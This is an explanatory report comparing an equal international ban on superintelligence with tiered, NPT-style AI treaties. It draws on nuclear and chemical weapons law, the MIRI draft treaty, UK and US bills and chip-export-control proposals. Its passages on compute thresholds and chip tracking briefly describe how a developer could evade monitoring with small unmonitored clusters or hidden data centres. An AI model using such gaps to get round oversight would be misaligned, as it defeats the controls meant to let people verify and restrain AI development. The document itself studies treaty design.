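# An equal ban on superintelligence or a two-tier AI treaty: legitimacy, negotiability and stability

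## How does an equal ban differ from a two-tier treaty?

A treaty on advanced AI would be an agreement between states, binding in international law, on what their governments and companies may build. Some proposals are for an equal ban, which forbids the same thing to every party. Others are for a tiered treaty, which lets a named or defined class of states do what it forbids to the others.

Weapons law has working examples of both, and people who draft AI treaties borrow from them. The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is tiered because it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids the rest from acquiring them. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) are equal bans.

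### Superintelligence, frontier states and training compute

Most of these proposals would forbid superintelligence. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a short public call for a prohibition, describes it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that calculates better than every mathematician but plans and negotiates worse than a competent manager would not meet this definition.

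A frontier state is one whose companies or agencies train the most capable AI models, currently mainly the United States and China. All other states are non-frontier states, though some have a lot of leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which builds key machines for making advanced chips, and Taiwan is home to TSMC, which makes most of those chips.

Superintelligence is defined by what a system can do, which nobody can measure with confidence before the system exists. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Aaron Scher (2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, getting closer every second without being able to see the edge. A treaty therefore needs to limit some other quantity that inspectors can check before a dangerous system is finished. Most proposals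 use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. This is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. An inspector who can count chips and hours can calculate an upper limit on the total without reading the company's code.

The chips are also easy to find, at least in bulk. Scher notes that they are specialised, expensive physical objects, and that one H100, a widely used AI chip, draws about as much power as an average home. A site with 50,000 of them uses as much electricity as a town. New chips come through a very narrow supply chain. Scher estimates that about three factories in the world make all the processor dies, though this is hard to confirm. The draft treaty would build on this by setting training-compute thresholds, banning training runs above one level and monitoring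 mid-sized runs.

Compute is only a proxy for capability, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. A compute threshold therefore becomes less strict over time unless somebody lowers it. The draft treaty would ban some AI research for this reason, and Scher concedes that checking such a ban looks hard. Small data centres are also a problem, because they are far easier to hide than a site that uses as much power as a town.

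### How the NPT divides its parties

Article IX(3) of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, sorts the parties by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet that definition: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

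One advantage of a date as a criterion is that it leaves no room for argument over who qualifies. It also closes the class for good. India and Pakistan tested their first devices later, so they could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would mean giving up their arsenals. The date did not oblige any state to join, and China and France acceded only in 1992, more than two decades after the treaty took effect, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026* from the Indian defence think tank MP-IDSA.

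Articles I and II then give the two classes different duties. Under Article I, a nuclear-weapon state must not transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever" or help any non-nuclear-weapon state make them. Under Article II, a non-nuclear-weapon state must not receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire them, or seek help in making them. Neither article grants the five a right to own nuclear weapons. Their privilege exists because Article I omits the ban on manufacture found in Article II. Article I also does not prohibit a nuclear-weapon state from helping another nuclear-weapon state make them.

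Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, a system of accounting and on-site checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all fissionable material in its peaceful nuclear work. It does not require this of the five nuclear-weapon states. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) lists only three non-nuclear-weapon states without a comprehensive safeguards agreement: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia. The article also bars all parties, including the five, from supplying fissionable material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards.

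In return, the non-nuclear states got two promises. Article IV affirms the "inalienable right" of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how, especially with developing regions. Article VI obliges each party, including the five nuclear-weapon states, to pursue "negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. The United Nations describes the NPT as the only multilateral treaty in which the nuclear-weapon states bind themselves to the goal of disarmament. But Article VI only requires them to negotiate, with no deadline and no inspections, and non-nuclear states have complained for decades about how the five have treated this duty.

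### The two equal bans

The CWC has no counterpart to Article IX(3). In Article I, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain or transfer chemical weapons, to use them, to prepare militarily for using them, or to help anyone else do so (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *CWC Treaty*). Each party must also destroy any chemical weapons it has.

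Most of the University of Oslo's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1993), a longer copy of the same treaty, sets out how to do this. A possessor must declare its weapons within 30 days of joining and give inspectors immediate access to them. It must begin destroying them within two years of joining and finish within ten years of the convention's entry into force in 1997. A state that joined after that deadline must destroy its weapons as soon as possible, in an order that the convention's Executive Council sets. Every possessor must also immediately stop all activity at its weapons factories, except the work needed to close them, and then destroy the factories.

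Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives every party the right to make and use toxic chemicals for purposes that the convention does not prohibit, subject to declarations and inspections that grow stricter with the danger of the chemical. A chemical ban can depend on purpose because the same substance may be a weapon in a shell and a raw material in a factory. An AI ban could depend on purpose much less, because a company that trained a superintelligence to design medicines would still have trained a superintelligence. One difference from earlier arms control that Scher lists is that more useful AI systems are also more dangerous.

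Nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, has 193 member states. Israel has signed the treaty but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither, according to the Arms Control Association. The members include states that had large stockpiles. An encyclopedia entry, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, lists Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria and the United States as having destroyed their declared stockpiles, along with one unnamed state, probably South Korea.

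The TPNW uses the same opening formula. Each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another state station them on its territory. Article 4 allows states that still have arsenals to join (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). Such a state must take its weapons off operational status immediately, submit a plan for verified elimination within 60 days, and destroy them by a deadline that the parties set. The TPNW also has a cut-off date, 7 July 2017, but it exempts no state. A state that held nuclear weapons after that date and scrapped them before joining must let an international authority verify that the programme is gone.

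No nuclear-armed state has accepted an equal ban on nuclear weapons. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) lists all nine as absent from the treaty, along with the countries under American nuclear protection (the NATO members, South Korea, Australia and Japan). The treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories at the end of November 2026, according to *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), a UN News report carried by allAfrica. Its first review conference closed on 4 December by calling on all other states to join, according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

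| | NPT (1968) | CWC (1993) | TPNW (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | All parties, with different duties for two classes | All parties, by the same prohibitions | All parties, by the same prohibitions |
| Who is exempt | Five states, from the ban on making and having the weapons | Nobody | Nobody |
| Did possessors join? | The five did; India, Israel and Pakistan did not; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Yes, and eight have destroyed their declared stocks | None of the nine |
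| How compliance is checked | IAEA safeguards, compulsory only for non-nuclear-weapon states | Declarations and OPCW inspections of weapons sites and of chemical industry | IAEA safeguards; a designated authority for states that disarm |
| Parties | 191, counting North Korea | 193 | 75 |

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons share a key phrase, "never under any circumstances", and neither exempts any member. Major possessors of chemical weapons joined the first, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the second, so equal wording alone does not determine who will sign.

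### Four ways for a treaty to be equal

Diplomats who call a treaty discriminatory may be making different complaints. A treaty can treat states equally or unequally in what it forbids, who governs it, who is inspected and the position it leaves them in. Treaties are equal in some of these respects and unequal in others more often than one might expect.

A ban is equal if it forbids the same things to every party, and the Chemical Weapons Convention fully meets that definition, but its burdens are uneven. Only a state with chemical weapons has anything to declare and destroy, and Article IV makes that state pay for the destruction and, as a rule, for the inspectors who monitor it. One clause applies to every party but falls especially heavily on Japan, which must destroy the chemical weapons it abandoned in China. In *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons*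 (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times gives China's side, reporting that Chinese delegates complained at a November meeting in The Hague that Japan had missed its deadlines.

The two kinds of treaty can also differ in who controls amendments. Under Article VIII of the NPT, as published by UNODA, an amendment needs a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Any one of the five can therefore block a change to the rules that favour them. Under the TPNW, two thirds of the parties can adopt an amendment, no state has a veto, and the amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

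An AI treaty could easily mix the two by forbidding superintelligence to everyone while giving the United States and China a veto over lifting the ban. This matters more for AI than it did for chemical weapons, because some of the proposed bans are conditional. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition that stays until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Some body would have to decide whether those conditions had been met, and the states that controlled it would hold a large privilege under a formally equal treaty.

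The NPT sends inspectors to the states that renounced nuclear weapons and exempts the states that kept them, whereas the CWC puts the heaviest scrutiny on possessors. That scrutiny extends to undeclared weapons. In August 2026 OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Syria's former government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). An equal ban that monitored AI chips would likewise direct most inspections to the states with the most chips. A tiered treaty modelled on the NPT would open data centres in non-frontier states to inspectors and exempt the largest ones in the world, but a tiered treaty need not include that exemption. Drafters could let a state continue its work while requiring it to admit inspectors.

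Treaties also differ in where they leave the parties once everyone has complied. The NPT leaves five states with nuclear weapons for as long as disarmament talks make no progress. The CWC leaves no party with a lawful chemical arsenal, but the United States and Russia gave theirs up while keeping thousands of nuclear warheads, and a poorer state may have given up the only deterrent it could afford. An equal ban on superintelligence would set the same limit for every state, but the frontier states would be much closer to it. They would keep their engineers, most of their chips and any models below the limit. A non-frontier government could accept that the rule is the same for all and still object that it locks in the frontier states' lead.

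### Legitimacy, negotiability and stability

Each of these designs can be judged on its legitimacy, negotiability and stability. A rule is legitimate if those bound by it believe that it is rightful and ought to be obeyed. Evidence of this belief includes what governments say, how they vote and whether they comply even when doing so is against their interests. Any of the four kinds of inequality can cause a treaty to lose legitimacy, including those that an equal ban leaves in place.

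A treaty is negotiable if the states that matter most to its success would sign and ratify it. The number of parties is a poor measure of this, since the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) has 75 and none of them has nuclear weapons. For an AI treaty, the signatures of the United States and China would do more to stop superintelligence than those of all the states without large data centres combined. The signatures of the states that host the chip industry would matter less than the first group's and more than the second's.

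A treaty is stable if its parties keep complying, catch cheating in time, and don't withdraw. Exit clauses affect how easily they can withdraw. A state may leave the NPT on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The TPNW requires twelve months' notice, and a state that is at war when that period ends remains bound until the fighting stops. The legal status of North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the NPT is still disputed, and Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported in November that Iranian legislators were discussing whether to leave too. The length of notice could matter even more in an AI treaty, because a frontier state that withdrew would already have the chips and engineers it needed to start training the next day.

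## Who wants superintelligence banned for every state, and what exactly do they ask?

The most prominent demand for a ban is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released on 22 October 2025. The one-sentence statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would remain until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

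Almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of that month, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. They included eight Nobel laureates, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The signatories' politics were unusually mixed, ranging from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign behind the TPNW, an equal ban on nuclear weapons, also signed.

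The sentence does not mention a treaty, a state or an enforcer. The United States could partly satisfy it with a law that bound only American companies, and some critics assumed this was the plan. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper that models the choice between racing and stopping as a game. The institute cited Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

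It is therefore an inference that the Statement would bind all states equally, and FLI's launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (now dated 27 March 2026), supports it only in part. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complains there that nobody developing these systems has been "asking humanity if this is OK". Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official who signed, calls the technology a common challenge for all of humanity. Both remarks fit a worldwide rule with no exempt class. But most of the announcement is about companies, and the public opinion it cites comes from a poll of Americans. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who also signed, describes the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

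The reasoning behind the Statement is the better evidence for reading it as an equal ban. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, one built in California is as dangerous as one built in Hangzhou, and a signatory who believes this has no grounds for exempting either. That reasoning does not settle who should measure the scientific consensus or whose public has to agree.

### From a statement to a treaty

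Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, asks for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), published in June in the online magazine Persuasion. The United States would first prohibit superintelligence at home and then build an agreement with other countries on a "trust but verify" basis. Each party would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence on its territory. If anyone outside the group tried to, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. The prohibition is equal, since Miotti argues that no country has an interest in any actor, "including itself", building the technology.

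Miotti's precedent, though, is tiered. In response to doubts that Washington and Beijing can cooperate, Miotti points out that people had the same doubts about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945. This is weak support for an equal ban, because the NPT let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their arsenals and did not open for signature until 1968, 23 years into that period.

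Miotti also counts more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada who have warned of an extinction-level threat and called for binding limits, "up to a ban", so some of them may want less than a prohibition. In January 2026 a member of the House of Lords urged the British government to champion an international agreement against superintelligence, according to Westminster Brief. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI had drafted. The bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems in the United Kingdom and create powers to monitor and control them. It would also restrict precursors to superintelligence and provide for negotiations on an international agreement, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026).

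Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support. They asked him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement and to assemble "a coalition of the willing", as Stan reported in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (2026). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. It was still exploring narrower measures against national-security risks, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Parliament scheduled the second reading for 13 November, but bills of this kind very rarely become law because they get so little parliamentary time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

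A ban adopted by a coalition of the willing would not bind the states outside it. If Britain and a few dozen like-minded governments banned superintelligence, they would stop work on their own soil, including at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, but American and Chinese companies could continue at home. The ban would resemble the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which sets the same prohibition for every state but which no nuclear-armed state has accepted.

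The American bill matters more here because it would bind companies in a frontier state. Independent Senator Bernie Sanders and Democratic Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

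The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, as Cappelletti wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). President Trump opposes the idea. At the UN General Assembly the day before the launch, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar acknowledged a complaint, partly from the tech industry, that the United States should not have to pause without an international agreement. Sanders answers that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That treaty was between two powers, and a ban on superintelligence everywhere would need many more. Both the British and the American sponsors leave the terms of that wider agreement to later negotiators.

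### Is superintelligence too vague to ban?

A common objection to all these proposals is that nobody can define superintelligence precisely enough to ban it. When a peer raised the subject in the House of Lords in January 2026, the official answer was that people still debate how to define superintelligence and whether it is achievable at all (Hansard, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

The campaigners' definitions of superintelligence vary considerably. The Statement requires an AI to outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, which FLI's launch announcement lowers to "most". The American bill sets a much lower bar, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It covers any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment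 of humanity. An AI as good as a competent professional at law, programming and accountancy could be a superintelligence under the bill but fall far short of the Statement's definition.

The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six it lists include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to deceive humans, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the sponsors' press release describes current models as automating research and hacking into computers, both of which are on the list. By the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw models that companies already sell.

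Some supporters would welcome that result, but it is a different policy from the one in the bill's title. The vagueness would do more damage in a treaty than in a national law, where courts can settle what "could lead to" means. Under a treaty, each government would interpret the phrase for itself and could accuse a rival of cheating over almost any capable model.

One reply is to let public AI safety institutes decide how close is too close, as in the 2024 proposal for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty described in *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*. A company could keep developing a general-purpose model if it showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002% a year, a figure borrowed from nuclear reactors. Reactor engineers can estimate the risk of an accident from data on failing pumps and valves, but AI researchers have no comparable method, so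 nobody can yet measure whether a model meets the threshold.

A more workable reply is to ban superintelligence in general terms and enforce the ban through something inspectors can count. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) does this in its draft treaty of November 2025, the most detailed current proposal for an equal ban.

### What the MIRI draft would forbid

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the draft and the reasons for it. Article I bars every party from developing or deploying superintelligence. The articles after it turn this into numerical limits, which MIRI's *Summary* lists:

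- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP on post-training, the further training of a model that already exists.
- A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval in advance and monitoring while it lasts.
- Nobody may keep a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored site.

Companies had already trained models well beyond these limits when the proposal was written. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times the ceiling, and around 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP. People could keep using existing models under the proposal, but nobody would be allowed to train new ones on that scale.

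The chip rule and the training rule work together. Suppose that an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, which is close to the best it can manage in practice. A developer cheating with one unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s would then need about two years of continuous computing to reach the ceiling of 10^24 operations. But the same cluster would pass the monitoring threshold of 10^22 in about a week. For runs just above that threshold, the treaty would depend on developers reporting themselves or on others reporting them.

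Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025 and are about what a well-funded university laboratory would have in its cluster. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, and setting the limits too high could be an irreversible mistake. The limits would also have to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued for four years, a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today.

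For this reason the draft also restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips and ways of spreading a training run over many sites. It allows narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers. The authors consider this feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

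The draft controls training and mostly leaves the use of finished models alone, an approach that may also be out of date. Scher and colleagues warned that it would no longer be enough once somebody had trained an AI that could substantially automate AI development, because such a system could find better algorithms without another large training run. Reason reported that in November 2026 the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If METR is right, a treaty signed now would also need to control how companies run their best models, and Scher and colleagues expected such controls to be more invasive.

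### Equal prohibitions and two governing states

The draft's prohibitions would apply equally to all states, including the United States and China. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to cover all countries to work. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

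Its governance is very unequal. An Executive Council, at first made up of the United States and China, would run the treaty by unanimous consensus. Only the Council could approve amendments. It would set the budget, approve short-notice inspections and appoint the head of the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's inspectorate. The inspectorate could update the thresholds, but either Council member could veto the change. A laboratory in Brazil planning a mid-sized training run would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, but Brazilian inspectors would have no say over a run in Seattle or Shanghai. Other parties would have some role, since each would send representatives to the division that decides which research to restrict.

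Scher and colleagues give two reasons for this arrangement. First, no treaty can work without the United States and China, so it has to accommodate their interests. Second, the treaty can adapt faster if fewer states must agree to a change. They expect the Council to admit other states that have significant power or leverage over AI development, but the draft does not guarantee any of them a seat.

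Bargaining power explains the arrangement better than the need for speed does. American and Chinese leaders would give up the most under the treaty, and they are unlikely to let a majority of other states decide for how long. A council of seven with rotating seats could also act quickly, and the draft already lets the head of the inspectorate change key thresholds for up to thirty days in an emergency.

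The objection is that the two states controlling the ban would also be the best placed to build superintelligence if it were relaxed. *The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post, predicts that whichever countries build superintelligence first will stop others from following, as the first nuclear powers did with non-proliferation. The post is about a race, but its concern also applies to a ban. Washington and Beijing could agree to raise the ceiling when it suited them and few other states had the chips to take advantage. Enforcement raises a similar problem, because the Council can confirm violations and recommend action against the violator. If its consensus rule also applies when a Council member is accused, the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves, and no other party could.

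The draft treaty would impose the same prohibition even on states that never joined it and had no part in writing it. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from MIRI's If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, accepts that some governments may refuse a ban and carry on, and concludes that monitoring and enforcement must be strict enough to stop them. The draft provides for export controls and sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military attacks on a site where somebody is developing superintelligence.

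The limits themselves don't depend on any of this. Negotiators could keep the chip and training rules and replace the Council. MIRI's writers introduced an earlier version of the treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that they are not policymakers or well versed in international law.

### Who would decide that a ban may end?

Most of these proposals would eventually lift the ban, but they differ on the conditions for lifting it and on who judges whether those conditions have been met.

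| Proposal | When the restrictions may end or loosen | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | After broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in | Not specified |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Never for superintelligence; for other advanced AI, once safety rules are in force | Congress could repeal the ban; the new department would write the rules |
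| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | When a developer shows that the risk from its model is below a set level | A regulator, with AI safety institutes |
| MIRI draft | Possibly after years of success in alignment research, agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse | The Executive Council, by consensus |

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The MIRI draft presents its conditions as suggestions open to debate, and political leaders might add others, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment.

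Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly cover withdrawal by a single state. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can end as its own text provides or by the consent of all its parties. If a superintelligence ban had no clause on ending it, Uruguay's consent would be as necessary as China's. The MIRI draft would replace this equal rule with a decision by two states.

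Finke judges possible conditions by four standards, in order of importance: whether they track the real level of risk, how much sovereignty they leave to states, whether everyone can see that they are met, and whether they have worked in earlier treaties. These standards conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it doesn't depend on whether the danger has passed, and companies could spend the ban's last years preparing to race. A council of safety experts might judge the danger better, but governments could still disagree with it, for instance because they worry more about unemployment, and might refuse to join a treaty that let the council overrule them. Companies with money at stake would also work hard to meet any written condition, whether or not they had made AI safer.

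The same difficulty affects the Statement's call for scientific consensus. Researchers disagree about how large the risk is, and a treaty would have to specify whose agreement counts and how much dissent is acceptable. Public buy-in is easier to measure, but a treaty would still have to say whether that means a worldwide majority, a majority in each country or the approval of each government.

As a compromise, Finke recommends a ban for a fixed period, during which a new organisation, founded at the start, would work out the conditions for safe development. States could then sign without first agreeing on what safety means. But this postpones the argument over who decides, because the membership of the new organisation would matter as much as that of MIRI's Executive Council. If the United States and China chose all its members, other states would again have no say in when the ban ended.

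Both proposals would also let individual states withdraw. Finke suggests allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far. Finke's concern is that an outsider might suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up, and the parties would then need to resume development in time to stay ahead. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must cooperate with steps to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. The two proposals make different assumptions about monitoring. Finke's treaty has no reliable way of stopping an outsider, so its members need to be able to leave quickly. MIRI's depends on finding nearly all the world's AI chips, and a short notice period would give a member that wanted to cheat a legal way to do the same thing.

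## What would a treaty that ranks states look like?

The main published designs for a tiered AI treaty are essays and academic papers that describe a bargain between states without drafting its articles, so they are much less detailed than the MIRI draft. MIRI also borrowed from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), using the NPT's Article I as the model for its own, but it left out the NPT's tiers.

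Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe the general form of such a treaty, which they call NPT+. A small club of major powers keeps the most advanced AI, prevents it from spreading, and agrees on how members may use it. Other states receive economic compensation, which could include use of the club's models over the internet. Members would not have to open their own laboratories to intrusive inspections, but they would remain free to build superintelligence. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that non-proliferation is not enough if the leaders always have a reason to risk building something more powerful. They think such a regime probably cannot avoid dividing the world into "haves" and "have-nots".

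### How chips make tiers enforceable

A club can deny AI to other states only if it controls something they need. In nuclear policy this is enriched uranium and plutonium, and in most of the AI proposals it is advanced chips. The governments that host the chip industry can require export licences, and a country without them can't buy enough of the latest chips to train a frontier model. Stockpiling helps only for a while, because new generations of chips make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months.

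The industry is concentrated enough for this to work. O'Keefe (2024) writes in *Chips for Peace* that more than 90% of the supply chain's value comes from the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the industry with the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states coordinate their controls on nuclear goods. Each dual-use good on that group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so five governments could run the system. It would not affect most electronics, since fewer than one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip.

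China is a frontier state but does not control the best chips. Some of that control belongs to the Netherlands, which is not a frontier state. A tiered treaty therefore needs the cooperation of some states that a ranking by AI capability would put in the lower tier. O'Keefe and Belfield both deal with this by building the upper tier around America's allies.

Belfield describes how the controls could become stricter in stages. At first, six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would report who owns each advanced chip. Auditors would then make random checks, and whoever was last responsible for a missing chip would have to answer for it. Later chips could reveal their rough location by how quickly they respond to a signal. They could also need a regularly renewed digital certificate to keep working, so suppliers could punish a state years after selling it the chips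 by letting the certificates lapse.

The leverage may not last. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that companies inside a club want to sell to countries outside it, and that governments relax controls when the threat seems to fade. After the Cold War, the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement replaced the Western committee that had strictly limited exports to the communist bloc. China is also trying to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. In 2024, Belfield thought this was years, if not decades, away. O'Keefe acknowledges that if China succeeds, a chip club without it would lose much of its power.

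### Two superpowers at the top

The smallest upper tier would consist of the United States and China. Kissinger and Allison (2023), in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, call them the only two AI superpowers and urge them to follow the example of Washington and Moscow, rival "duopolists" that both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. The essay recommends private talks between the two presidents, followed by formal negotiations that would at first include only countries with advanced AI programmes. The aim would be an international framework and an agency like the IAEA.

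Kissinger and Allison reject calls for a pause or a global controlling body because these would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. The NPT precedent they cite suggests a tiered treaty, but their essay goes no further than who should negotiate first and does not specify what the other states would renounce or receive.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) explains in more detail how to keep AI from spreading, but its proposal would deny AI to far fewer states. Its nonproliferation policy targets "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states, and would give them nothing in return for going without AI. Governments would treat AI chips much as they treat enriched uranium. A seller would apply for a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and officers would visit data centres to check that the chips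 were still there. Buyers with a good record could earn exemptions if they reported every resale or relocation.

Most states are neither superpowers nor rogues. Brazil or Germany could buy chips under this system, and the chip rules alone would not stop either from training a large model. But if either tried to build superintelligence, rival states would be expected under the strategy to sabotage the project if it seemed to threaten them. This would create a middle tier of states that are allowed to buy chips but lack the means to protect an ambitious project of their own or to stop someone else's.

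The strategy consists mostly of policies that a government could begin alone. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China would track its chips more carefully once the United States did, since neither country gains if terrorists get the chips. One of the international agreements they suggest would treat states equally. It would prohibit anyone, including American and Chinese companies, from publishing the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of an AI as capable as an expert virologist.

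### Clubs that other states can join

O'Keefe's essay of July 2024 is an early version of a different bargain, in which states can earn their way in. The name *Chips for Peace* recalls President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, which offered help with civilian nuclear technology alongside limits on its military use. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, but most states could join if they accepted three commitments:

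- They would make frontier AI developers within their jurisdiction meet common safety standards.
- The states that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South.
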